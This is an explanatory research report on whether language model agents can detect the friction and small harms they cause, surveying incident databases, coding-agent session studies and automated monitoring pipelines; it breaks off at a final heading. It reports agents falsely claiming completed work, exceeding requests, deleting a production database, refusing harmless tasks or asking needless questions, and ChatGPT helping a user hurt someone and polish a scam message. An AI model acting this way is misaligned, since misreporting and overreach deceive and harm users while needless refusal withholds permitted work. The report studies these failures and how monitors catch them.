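# Whether language model agents can detect the friction and low-grade harm they cause

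## What friction and low-grade harm are, and what detecting them requires

A language model agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps by using tools, for example to edit files, send email, change records or make bookings. Companies and private users now let such agents work for long stretches with little supervision. A few of the resulting failures make the news, as when a coding agent deletes a production database. Most only waste ten minutes of somebody's time or a little money, and hardly anyone investigates them. The agent was there when they happened, so it is an obvious candidate for finding them. In this report, self-audit means any review of an agent's conduct by the same agent or the same model, during the work or afterwards.

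In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refunds by reading orders, calling the payment system and writing to customers. It has three bad habits. It asks customers to confirm what they just told it. It sometimes writes "I have refunded your money" when the payment system has rejected the request. After each exchange, it also sends two reminders to rate the service, which nobody at the shop told it to send and few customers want. Most refunds go through, most annoyed customers let the matter go, and the shop's managers see nothing unusual.

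The needless questions are friction, meaning avoidable effort, delay, confusion or annoyance that an agent causes the people it works for or among. The false refund notices are low-grade harm, meaning real damage that is small or reversible in each instance and triggers no alert, though it may add up. A customer goes without forty dollars for two weeks and perhaps pays an overdraft fee, but the shop can fix this once someone knows about it. The reminders begin as friction and become harm when enough customers block the shop's address and then miss a notice that a product is unsafe.

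Real users describe all three habits. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) listed 23 ways agents mishandle delegated work, then used a classifier to find 6,623 instances in 163,487 Reddit posts. False accounts of what the agent had done made up 10.3% of the instances, work outside the task 7.5%, and needless requests for permission or input 1.2%. These shares reflect what people bother to post about. Agents also often ask the wrong questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, 53% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had already stated, and only 24% were about one the user had left out.

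### What the definitions exclude

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The refund agent would have to withhold forty dollars from 25 million customers to reach a billion dollars, and even then the losses would be hard to count as a single incident. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* sets a much lower bar for an "AI incident", which is any event or series of events in which an AI system leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The missing forty dollars might qualify as harm to property, but the needless questions would not meet either definition.

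Task failure is also distinct from friction. If the payment system is down and the agent tells the customer so at once, the task has failed with little friction. An agent can also finish a task and wear out everyone involved. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) accounts for this when it replays recorded coding sessions with new agents and a simulated user. It multiplies the share of the user's goals that the agent met by (n_real + 1)/(n_sim + 1), where n_real is the number of follow-up messages the real user sent and n_sim is the number the simulated user sent. If the real user sent three, an agent that meets every goal but needs seven messages scores 1 × 4/8 = 0.5. An agent that meets half the goals with three messages gets the same score, which is a reason to look at the share of goals met and the number of messages separately as well. The formula also leaves out annoyance that never leads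 to a message.

Deliberate misconduct differs in its aim. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classifies the operator, the person or company that deploys the agent, as benign if the harm is accidental and malicious if the agent was deployed to cause it. The refund agent has a benign operator. It is harder to settle whether the agent itself "meant" to mislead the customer, but the definition of low-grade harm does not depend on this, because the customer loses money either way. The agent's intent does matter for self-audit, because an agent that missed an error message may find it on a second look, while an agent that conceals its faults will not report them reliably.

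### The range of trouble on record

Wang, Zhu and colleagues mapped a wider range of problems in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (November 2026). They searched the 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, by product name, by an "agentic" tag and by words in the titles. Removing duplicates left 950 candidates. They checked each against its press sources and excluded 255 because the system was not an agent, it had done no actual harm, or the harm did not arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers wrote short descriptions of what had broken down in 200 of them, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups with their colleagues over more than sixteen rounds until they had a stable set of twelve "failure modes". The two then coded 139 incidents independently. Their agreement,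 measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 depending on the mode.

They also coded autonomy as low when the user takes part in each step, and high when the agent leads and the user only delegates, approves or watches.

| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | At high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
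| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility of what the agent is doing | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation: doing more than the user asked | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
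| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy emotional and cognitive dependency | 54 | 5 |

One incident can show several modes, and severity varies widely within them. Under boundary violation, a journalist asks an agent to find cheap eggs and it buys a dozen for about $31, while other entries in the collection involve deaths. The refund agent's reminders would count as a boundary violation and its false notices as a failure that goes undetected. Its needless questions fit none of the twelve modes, probably because people don't file incident reports about such minor annoyances. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the public record may favour severe outcomes, and that failures which organisations catch internally or never notice rarely appear in it. The table therefore shows what kinds of trouble occur but not how often, and it covers minor and unnoticed trouble least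 well.

Asking users only partly fills the gap. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of agents to recall a failure, and about half could describe a specific one. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories, but when the same people read short scenarios, every category was familiar to at least one of them. They also tended to rate more severe failures as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the categories). They rated needless questions among the least serious failures, with an average of 1.93 on a five-point scale, and false accounts of completed work as both serious and hard to notice.

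### Three hard cases

A confirmation prompt takes time whenever it appears but only occasionally prevents an error. It is friction only if that effort is avoidable, which here means that one could remove it without losing something worth more. Other writers use the term more widely. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes "design friction", which deliberately slows people down to protect their judgment, for example in programming tools that make them explain or predict AI-written code. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), a study of 250,000 conversations, classifies each moment of friction by whether it proved productive.

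One way to measure the friction an agent's questions cause is to count those it asks when the answer would have been yes anyway. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* for Fo, an assistant made by their own company. They tested it in a simulated world with traps, such as a request that suggests sending an email without clearly authorising it. Each trap had a matching task in which taking the action was right. On the trap tasks, Fo drew 0.82 replies per run from the simulated user, against 0.23 to 0.50 for three models with only basic instructions. The researchers found no clear harm in 172 of Fo's trap runs, and 34, 15 and 27 clear harms in a similar number of runs of each of the other models. On the matching tasks, Fo still needed 0.42 replies per run, against 0.06 to 0.19 for the others, so its caution added friction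 even when acting was right. Fo's instructions also differed in other ways, so its safer record can't be attributed to the questions alone.

A prompt that works as a safeguard early in a session can also become friction through repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, though they reject 39% of the plans it proposes. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt in each session displayed a plainly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published this to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers had no code of their own to protect, so real users may well do better than 13.6%. The decline fits evidence in *Don't Let AI Agents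 YOLO Your Files* (2026), where 80 of 290 reports involved actions that users had let through automatically, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The refund agent therefore has good reason to ask before it pays money into a new bank account, but not to ask about the colour of the jacket.

An agent can also please its user while causing trouble for someone else. Suppose the refund agent promises an impatient customer a same-day collection and then sends the warehouse five urgent messages. The customer is delighted, but a clerk loses an hour. This is friction, because the definition covers the people an agent works among as well as those it works for. Wang and colleagues record a more serious case, in which an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore the place. Economists call harm to people outside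 a transaction an externality, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) extends the idea to agents' actions. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found clearly visible effects on third parties in 30 of the artifacts it examined, but rarely any notice to those people or any way for them to challenge the act. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an agent has caused no trouble.

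Some acts do no harm once but a good deal when an agent repeats them a thousand times. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) uses "accumulative AI risk" for risk that develops through the repetition, ordering, persistence or feedback of people's exchanges with AI. The second reminder email is an example, and so is the misconfigured price-monitoring agent in *Who Owns This Agent?*, whose millions of queries an hour slow a service for everyone else. Such acts are best judged together, as a practice. A rule that sends two reminders after every exchange is low-grade harm, even though one reminder is trivial and the harm isn't visible in any single session.

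### Five requirements for detection

People can learn about friction or low-grade harm from the agent that caused it only if five things happen. Evidence must reach the agent. The agent must recognize that the evidence indicates a problem, trace the problem to its own conduct, and report it. Someone must then be able to link that report to other instances. Any one of these steps can fail even when the others work.

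Sometimes the evidence of a fault never reaches the agent, as when the payment system accepts a refund request and rejects it overnight. The transcript (the record of a session's messages, tool calls, tool results and sometimes the model's reasoning) then shows a success, and the agent can't find the fault by reflecting on it, however honestly. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) deliberately creates this situation in 600 office tasks where an agent has to book or order something for a third person. One page contains a fact about the person (she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C) and another contains a fact about the item (the hot tub is at 40 °C). Only the combination is dangerous. Many of these harms are more serious than low-grade ones, but the design separates the steps well because server logs record which pages the agent opened and what it confirmed. When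 the fact about the person was in an email that the task gave no reason to open, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never opened it when running without step-by-step reasoning, and opened it in 6% of runs with reasoning. It made the harmful booking in more than 90% of cases. In the nine runs where it opened the email, it stopped in eight.

Recognition fails when the refund agent takes "yes, as I said, the blue one" as a confirmation and misses the irritation. In SEAM, the general-purpose models opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of the runs where it was on their path. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did not mention the fact about the person in 98.8% of the runs that ended in harm. The models could read the page, since they stated the recorded fact correctly in 84 to 95% of tasks when asked separately, but they did not connect it with what they were about to do.

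An agent may also see that something is wrong but blame the wrong cause. For example, a customer writes that the money has not come, and the refund agent answers that banks can be slow. The agent has the evidence and knows there is a problem, but does not suspect its own notice. SEAM does not test whether an agent can identify the cause of a harm, because the harmful act in SEAM is always the agent's own next click. In real use, several causes can act together. Li and colleagues give the example of a person who grows more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may be contributing to the isolation, responding to it, or both.

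An agent can fail at reporting even when every earlier step succeeds. The refund agent's reasoning notes that the payment call returned an error, but the agent tells the customer that the refund was made. This is a false success, in which the agent says a task is done when the state of the system shows that it is not. SEAM documents a similar failure. With reasoning on, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking in at least 63 to 69% of its harmful runs. Across all its runs on the harmful tasks, it committed the harmful act without telling the user in 50.3% and with a warning in 1.6%.

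The proprietary models in the same study caused much less harm, but some created friction by leaving users to finish harmless bookings by hand. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1-sol took the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs. But Claude Opus 5 without reasoning stopped before finishing 32.5% of the harmless twin tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 at low effort stopped before finishing 20.9%. GPT-6.1-sol at low effort had the best balance, taking the harmful action in 3.6% of runs and completing 83.6% of the harmless tasks.

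Linking similar cases is the requirement no agent can meet from inside one session. If the refund agent files a note each time a customer complains of missing money, and sixty notes go to sixty separate support tickets that clerks resolve with an apology, the shop still does not know that its agent misreads one type of error, even though every note is accurate. Public records have a similar weakness. Neither collection that Wang and colleagues used records how autonomously the agent was running, whether a checkpoint existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who bore the consequences, all of which would help group similar cases.

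All five steps must succeed, so moderate weakness at each one compounds. If each step succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Four kinds of reviewer

Whether friction and low-grade harm can be detected depends on who looks and when. Only the agent *mid-task* can still prevent the harm, but it is focused on the next step and the consequences have not yet occurred. When asked *afterwards in the same conversation*, the agent has more of the record, including its own assurances to the customer. In a *fresh context*, the same model judges the transcript or the finished work in a new conversation. *A different model or a person* has different habits of judgment and perhaps different blind spots.

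SEAM allows a rough comparison of the mid-task agent with a fresh context. Zhou and colleagues halted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash one click before the booking and asked whether the action should go ahead. The agent answered "stop" in 29 to 45% of harmful tasks when the fact about the person was on the booking site's own record, but in only 2 to 14% when it had read the fact several screens earlier in an email. In a separate query that showed all the pages of a task together, models that reasoned first answered "stop" in 90 to 97% of harmful tasks. Some of that gap arises because someone had already picked out the few pages that mattered, which a fresh reviewer of a long transcript would have to do unaided.

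When the damage is obvious, asking an agent about it afterwards can produce a frank answer. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds and then wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Less obvious harm is harder to detect this way, because nothing prompts the agent to admit it. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) suggests that a model also tends to approve its own work when it reviews that work in the same conversation, because the instructions, reasoning and trade-offs there anchor its judgment. A fresh session would remove that anchor, but it would not supply missing evidence, and neither would a different model or a person reading the same transcript. Any reviewer would need access to the payment system to find the overnight rejection.

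### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 conversations and 40 contain a false refund notice. A reviewer flags 50 conversations, 30 of them correctly. The reviewer's *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 30/50, or 60%. Its *recall*, the share of real cases that it flags, is 30/40, or 75%. Lower precision means more false flags for someone to check, and lower recall means the reviewer misses more customers who are still waiting for their money.

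A reviewer's precision depends heavily on how common bad conversations are. The reviewer above raises a false alarm in 20 of 960 sound conversations, about 2%. If only 4 conversations in 1,000 were bad and the reviewer performed just as well, it would catch 3 of them and raise about 21 false alarms, for a precision of roughly 12%. When faults are this rare, most of even a good reviewer's alarms are false, and acting on them can cause friction.

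Many detectors give a score instead of a yes or no, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate bad cases from good ones. It is the chance that a random bad case scores higher than a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two bad conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad conversation scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Unlike precision, AUROC does not change when bad cases become rarer, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms.

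Mittal and colleagues ran a classifier over Reddit with a high confidence threshold to favour precision, which usually lowers recall. On a sample that two of them labelled by hand, it reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.66. Its true recall is probably lower, because most of the sample came from posts the classifier had already flagged, so failures it overlooked entirely were unlikely to be included.

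F1 is a single figure often used in place of both measures. It is twice their product divided by their sum, so the refund reviewer's F1 is about 67%. Measured by F1, the advantage of a fresh context looks small so far. *Cross-Context Review* tested the idea in 360 sessions on 30 pieces of work with 150 known errors, and reported that review in a fresh session beat review in the same conversation. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalyzed the data, leaving out one run of uncertain origin, and found an F1 of 28.6% for the fresh context against 27.1% for the same conversation, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Both scores are low, since an F1 under 30% means that the reviewer missed most of the errors, that most of its flags were wrong, or both.

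## What users' reactions reveal about the friction agents cause

When an agent misses its own mistake, the user may point it out. In the refund example, a customer who writes "I already told you that" is pointing out that the agent's question was needless. The agent or a later reviewer can read that remark in the transcript. Several research groups and companies have searched large collections of real sessions for such reactions, usually using a language model.

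### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions from 1,639 code repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. They took 14,789 from SpecStory, a tool that saves chats with coding agents as text files, which some developers publish along with their code. The other 5,785 came from an early release of SWE-chat, a collection of sessions by developers who agreed to public logging. Some sessions took place in a code editor, where developers tend to work closely with the agent, and others on the command line, where they tend to hand over larger jobs. The SpecStory files don't record which model was used, so the results can't be broken down by model.

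The researchers looked for breakdowns revealed by a developer correcting the agent or objecting to what it did. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, since an objection in the eighth message may only make sense next to an instruction in the third. For each breakdown, it wrote a short record of what the developer wanted, what the agent did, how the developer responded and what damage resulted, with quotations and turn numbers as evidence. In a second pass, the same model checked whether the quotations supported each record, and kept 16,118 of 29,896 records. It then labelled each remaining episode by form, cause, damage and resolution.

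Two human annotators reviewed a sample of 200 surviving records and judged 93% of them to be genuine breakdowns. They also read 30 sessions to look for breakdowns the model had missed, and rated its completeness at 1.77 out of 2 on average. On 100 records that two researchers labelled by hand, GPT-5.4 matched their agreed labels 82% of the time on average. It did worst on the severity of the damage, at 64%, but the two researchers had agreed with each other on only 71% of those labels.

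The table gives the share of episodes that took each form. An episode can have more than one.

| What the agent did | All episodes | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
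| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Issued malformed commands | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In 90.5% of episodes, the agent caused only friction, which took up the developer's effort and reduced their trust. For instance, one developer asked whether a page of memes could have pagination. The agent built infinite scrolling and called it pagination, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. In another 8.4% of episodes, the agent did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a build. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In one, an agent asked to help with passwordless login changed the cloud configuration in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing user data.

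The exact split between lost effort and reversible damage is uncertain. When the researchers reran their pipeline on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, its results differed most from the original model's at that boundary, although hard-to-reverse damage was below 2% with both models.

The 22.6% that involved misreporting come to about 3,600 episodes. In one, the developer asked the agent to recheck its work on "task 211" item by item and confirm that everything worked. The agent wrongly replied that all ten tasks were in place and the feature was functionally complete. The developer's next message was a database error about a missing column.

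### Why validation discarded nearly half of the findings

Tang and colleagues added the second pass after reading 100 first-pass records by hand and noticing two recurring errors, which occurred even though the model's instructions already required firm evidence. The second pass rejected 13,778 records, 46% of those the first pass had found.

In 42.3% of the rejected records, the model applied its own expectations. It flagged an agent for acting without asking first, or for making a change nobody had requested, when the developer had shown no sign of minding.

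The other 57.7% relied on context that the log did not contain. Most often, the model flagged an agent for never doing the work it described, when the agent might have edited the files outside the recorded chat. That mistake made up 35.7% of the rejections, or about 4,900 records. In other cases, the session ended before the agent could finish, or the flag depended on facts about the project that were missing from the evidence.

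A reviewer of the refund agent could easily make both errors. It might read "I have refunded your money", see no payment call in the chat log, and report that the message was false, even though the payment system has a record of the call. It might also count every confirmation question as friction, including the ones customers were glad to answer. An agent reviewing its own old transcripts would be in much the same position as GPT-5.4 was here, and these results suggest that a single pass would produce almost as many unsupported findings as supported ones.

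Describing the likely errors to the model helped it reject many more invalid records. When the researchers removed the descriptions of the eight types of invalid record from the second-pass instructions and left only the general criterion, the model kept 74% of records instead of 56%. They read 30 of the extra records and found that 27 were false positives.

A rejected record may still be correct, because a developer can be annoyed and say nothing. Tang and colleagues required visible evidence, which improved precision but left out friction that people put up with in silence.

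### How often agents correct themselves unprompted

Only 1,504 of the 16,118 episodes (9.3%) had a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%, or about 45 episodes.

The study collected breakdowns that developers had objected to, so its 3% figure doesn't measure what share of their mistakes agents catch. If an agent notices a bad edit and repairs it before the developer reads it, the developer usually has nothing to object to. The method therefore excludes most successful self-corrections. A few could still be included, because the log alone could show that an agent had broken an explicit instruction, though recording a misread intention required a visible objection. The outcome of the other 90.7% of episodes is also unknown, and Tang and colleagues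 point out that people are more likely to report a failure than to confirm that something now works.

The data show only that in roughly 16,000 episodes, any checks the agent made failed to keep a problem from reaching the developer, and that the agent then seldom fixed the problem without a complaint. To measure self-correction properly, researchers would have to start from all of an agent's errors, including those nobody complained about, and count how many the agent caught before anyone else did.

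The few self-corrections suggest when agents notice their mistakes. They were unusually common for malformed commands, at 20.2%. (This must be a share of the resolved cases, since a fifth of all malformed-command episodes would exceed the study's 45 self-corrections.) Tang and colleagues explain that a bad command often produces an immediate error message. Misread intentions and broken constraints produce no such message, so the agent may learn of them only when the developer objects.

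The number of breakdowns per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, which suggests some improvement. Misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining breakdowns, but the increase was not statistically significant when the researchers analyzed editor and command-line sessions separately. Command-line sessions, where misreporting is more common, became a larger part of the data over the same period, which may explain some of the increase.

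### How much friction there is

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate of complaint in *SWE-chat*. The September 2026 version of their collection has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories. In its sessions with Claude Code, users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, or 50.2% including the times they interrupted the agent mid-task. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

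Tang and colleagues found 0.051 breakdowns per user message in command-line sessions, many of them from an earlier release of the same collection. That is about a ninth of the SWE-chat pushback rate, probably mainly because the two studies count different things. SWE-chat counts each objection separately, even if five concern the same bug, and its definition of a correction includes users changing their minds ("actually, let's do X instead"), which may not be the agent's fault. SWE-chat's labels are also rough. Baumann and colleagues used a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, because it was cheap to run on long transcripts. On 100 test prompts, its labels matched the human verdict on whether there was any pushback 79% of the time, while two people agreed on 94% of a similar set. To tell whether an agent is getting less annoying, researchers therefore need to keep the definition and the classifier fixed.

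Developers also react by deleting agents' code. Baumann and colleagues replayed every edit the agents made and compared the result with what the developer finally committed (saved to the project's history). Of the lines agents wrote, 59.4% survived into commits, developers deleted 29.8%, and agents overwrote most of the rest, typically after a complaint. The researchers checked 100 deletions by hand, and in 92 of them the code did not come back in any form. Deletions reveal some dissatisfaction that developers don't put into words, although developers may also delete code they wanted only as an experiment. The surviving share was 44.3% in the earlier April 2026 release. Agents may have improved since then, but the number of repositories also more than tripled and the mix of agents changed.

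Some friction is productive, so even an accurate count of friction would not measure damage. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* covers 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website from April and May 2026 and excludes the company's agent products. For privacy, the researchers saw only grouped results from an Anthropic analysis tool called Clio. They defined friction as anything in the conversation that slowed the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. A language model classified the friction as productive if it led to clarification, refinement or learning, unproductive if it led to confusion, delay or failure, and mixed if it did both.

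Whether friction was productive depended on the topic and on what the user did next. In a third of topics, friction was frequent and often productive. These topics, which include software debugging and brand design, contained 40.8% of the consequential or high-stakes tasks. Friction was productive in 81.5% of conversations where users challenged the model's reasoning and 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Rewording a request worked less well, and was unproductive in 19.8% of conversations. Much of the productive friction would not count as friction in this report's sense, because the effort was worth making. A detector that reacts to every objection would not distinguish a useful argument about a bug from a customer's fifth attempt to explain which jacket they want.

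The study also attributes 38.6% of the friction to the model, 19.4% to the user, and the remaining 42.0% to both, typically because the user left something out and the model guessed wrong. These shares deserve caution because the labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a relative of the model under review, and the researchers could not check them against the Claude.ai conversations. Instead, they tested each question on ten public conversations. Haiku's labels at first matched theirs 56% of the time, and they adjusted the wording until it got all ten right.

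### From a worsening mood to a diagnosis

Users don't always say what is wrong, and sometimes they don't know. OpenAI has tried to use their mood as a clue. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a procedure with three steps:

1. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings permit it, and picks out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
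2. The model considers whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. It writes a diagnosis with quotations as evidence.
3. Models group and summarize the diagnoses, so that staff can see which faults recur.

In this procedure, the user's mood only determines where to look. A user may be upset because of bad news, so the second step is meant to separate such cases from cases where ChatGPT was at fault. Sheahan also says that OpenAI does not use mood as a training target here. A model trained to keep people cheerful might learn to flatter them.

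One of the cases, which Sheahan calls "nagging opt-ins", closely resembles the refund agent's needless questions. Across eight consecutive turns, ChatGPT ended almost every message by asking whether the user wanted it to continue, instead of taking the obvious next step. Eventually the user said no. Each question was harmless by itself, so a reviewer who checked one message at a time would probably have passed them all. The judging model detected the repetition and described it as annoying in aggregate. Even so, the behaviour was only a borderline breach of a rule against redundant text in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

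In another case, the user's reaction gave the model evidence it could not have had earlier. A user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request could have meant either some cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and reported that all their data was gone. Sheahan notes that the wrong assumption would have been hard to detect without that message.

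Conversations in which the mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a Model Spec violation. This makes them a better place to search than a random sample, but searching only them would still miss many violations. If the mood worsened in 10% of conversations, and these were twice as likely as the others to contain a violation, they would account for 0.2/1.1, or about 18%, of all conversations with violations. OpenAI has not published the real proportions.

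Stronger models were better judges. OpenAI built a test set from real conversations and from people's deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and human experts rated how serious each problem was. F1 scores and severity ratings both improved from o1 to o3 to GPT-5. The gain in F1 came from better recall, meaning the stronger judges found problems that the weaker ones missed. Giving a judge more time to think helped less. All three judges are older than the leading models of December 2026, which should do better still if the trend has continued. However, the test set contained a higher proportion of bad cases than real traffic does, so its scores are a poor guide to how many false alarms a judge would raise in daily use.

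This also partly tests whether a model can audit its own work. GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote the responses in the test set, so the GPT-5 judge was sometimes reviewing GPT-5's responses in a fresh context. Sheahan does not report those cases separately.

### From friction to a fix

A diagnosis helps users only if someone acts on it. Factory's *Signals* (2026) describes how the maker of a coding agent called Droid tries to automate that part as well. Each day the system collects the previous 24 hours of sessions, keeps those with at least thirty steps, and sends them to GPT-5.2. The model looks for signs of struggle, such as:

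- three or more messages in a row that restate the same request
- words like "broken" or "frustrating"
- commands to undo or revert something
- tool calls that the user rejects
- a file that the user keeps adding to the agent's working material and taking out again

It rates each moment's severity and describes the moment in general terms, without quoting the user, so Factory's staff don't have to read private conversations.

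The list of signs can grow. The system groups similar descriptions of friction, and when a group fits none of the existing categories, the model proposes a new one. The last sign on the list above, which Factory calls "context churn", began as one of these proposals. Factory says it often appears minutes before users become openly annoyed.

The system also compares the friction with error logs and release dates to find causes that a transcript alone could not establish. If users start rephrasing their requests whenever a certain service times out, the likely cause is the service, not the agent's understanding of language. When a pattern becomes frequent enough, the system opens a ticket. Droid takes it, writes a fix and reviews its own code, and a person then approves the change.

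This arrangement overcomes two of the obstacles from the previous section. It links similar cases across thousands of sessions, and it uses evidence from outside the conversation to find a cause. But the same detector may be used both to find a problem and to check whether the fix worked. Factory reports that repeated rephrasing fell by 30% within 48 hours of a change to how Droid handles ambiguous requests, and says that nobody had to read any sessions to verify this. Droid may have understood users better, or users may have given up sooner, and the number of rephrasings would fall in either case.

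Factory's figures are weak evidence. The company says that the loop resolves 73% of issues automatically but doesn't explain how it counts them. Its sample daily report lists 1,946 analyzed sessions, 34 of them with friction, and gives the share as "27%" when it is actually 1.7%. The report's last line lists 3 batches, but its summary lists 39, so the percentage may refer to only a small part of the day's sessions. A chart of "a few randomly sampled sessions" on the same page shows friction in 58% of them.

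Tang and colleagues similarly propose running their method continuously on live sessions to give feedback to developers and to the companies that build agents. They mention the /insights command in Claude Code as an early step. Such a system might not always be able to identify the cause of a problem, because in 26.9% of all episodes, and 48.2% of those with misreporting, the conversation showed that something had gone wrong but not why. They suggest recording snapshots of the project's state alongside the chat.

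### Users who say nothing

All of these methods depend on somebody reacting, and many people don't. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024, and found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong, in 12% the failure was visible, and the rest were mixed. Some users accepted a confident wrong answer. Others got a plausible answer to a question they hadn't asked, or left.

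The 79% figure overstates how often users stay silent in the middle of a long task. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so had no chance to complain later. Among conversations with several turns, 50% of failures were invisible. The researchers also had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was almost guaranteed because every conversation in this test consisted of one prompt and one answer.

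A deeper problem with counting silent failures is that, without a complaint from the user, reviewers have only their own judgment of what a good answer would have been. Tang and colleagues rejected thousands of records because they rested only on that kind of judgment. Requiring a visible reaction reduces the risk of reporting friction that nobody felt, but it misses the silent cases. Potts and Sudhof's judge was much more capable than the models it was judging, an advantage that live monitoring often lacks.

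Users are probably least likely to stay silent when they can check the work themselves. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, whose users are often experts and can see when code doesn't run. But when the refund agent tells a customer that the money is on its way, the customer has no reason to object until it fails to arrive, and by then the conversation is over.

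Developers also object less when they check the agent's work less closely. In the SWE-chat sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of its lines, compared with 55.9% in sessions where they wrote some of the code themselves. But an automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per thousand lines in the first group and 0.15 in the second. Judging the agent only by developers' reactions would miss this difference. Baumann and colleagues suggest that the developers may have accepted more code because they scrutinized it less.

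The most dissatisfied users may be missing from the data. SWE-chat includes a session only if it is linked to a commit, so a developer who gives up and discards all the work leaves no record. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would be 58.6. Factory's thirty-step minimum also excludes anyone who gives up early.

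### People outside the conversation

Some of the people an agent affects never write to it. In one of Sheahan's cases, a user wanted to make a girl they were interested in cry, and ChatGPT suggested increasingly harsh tactics. OpenAI's search found the conversation because the user became anxious while waiting for the girl to reply. The Model Spec rule that ChatGPT broke is meant to protect people like the girl, whose feelings aren't in the transcript. If the tactics had worked and pleased the user, the search would have had no drop in mood to detect. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search found that conversation because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch".

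Third parties may not know an agent is involved. Wang and colleagues cite a bot based on GPT-3 that answered questions on Reddit for a week while readers took it for a person and upvoted its comments. People who don't know about an agent can't complain about it, and the agent's operator is unlikely to see any complaint they do make. When the refund agent sends the warehouse five urgent messages, for example, the clerk probably complains to a colleague.

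### Users who like what harms them

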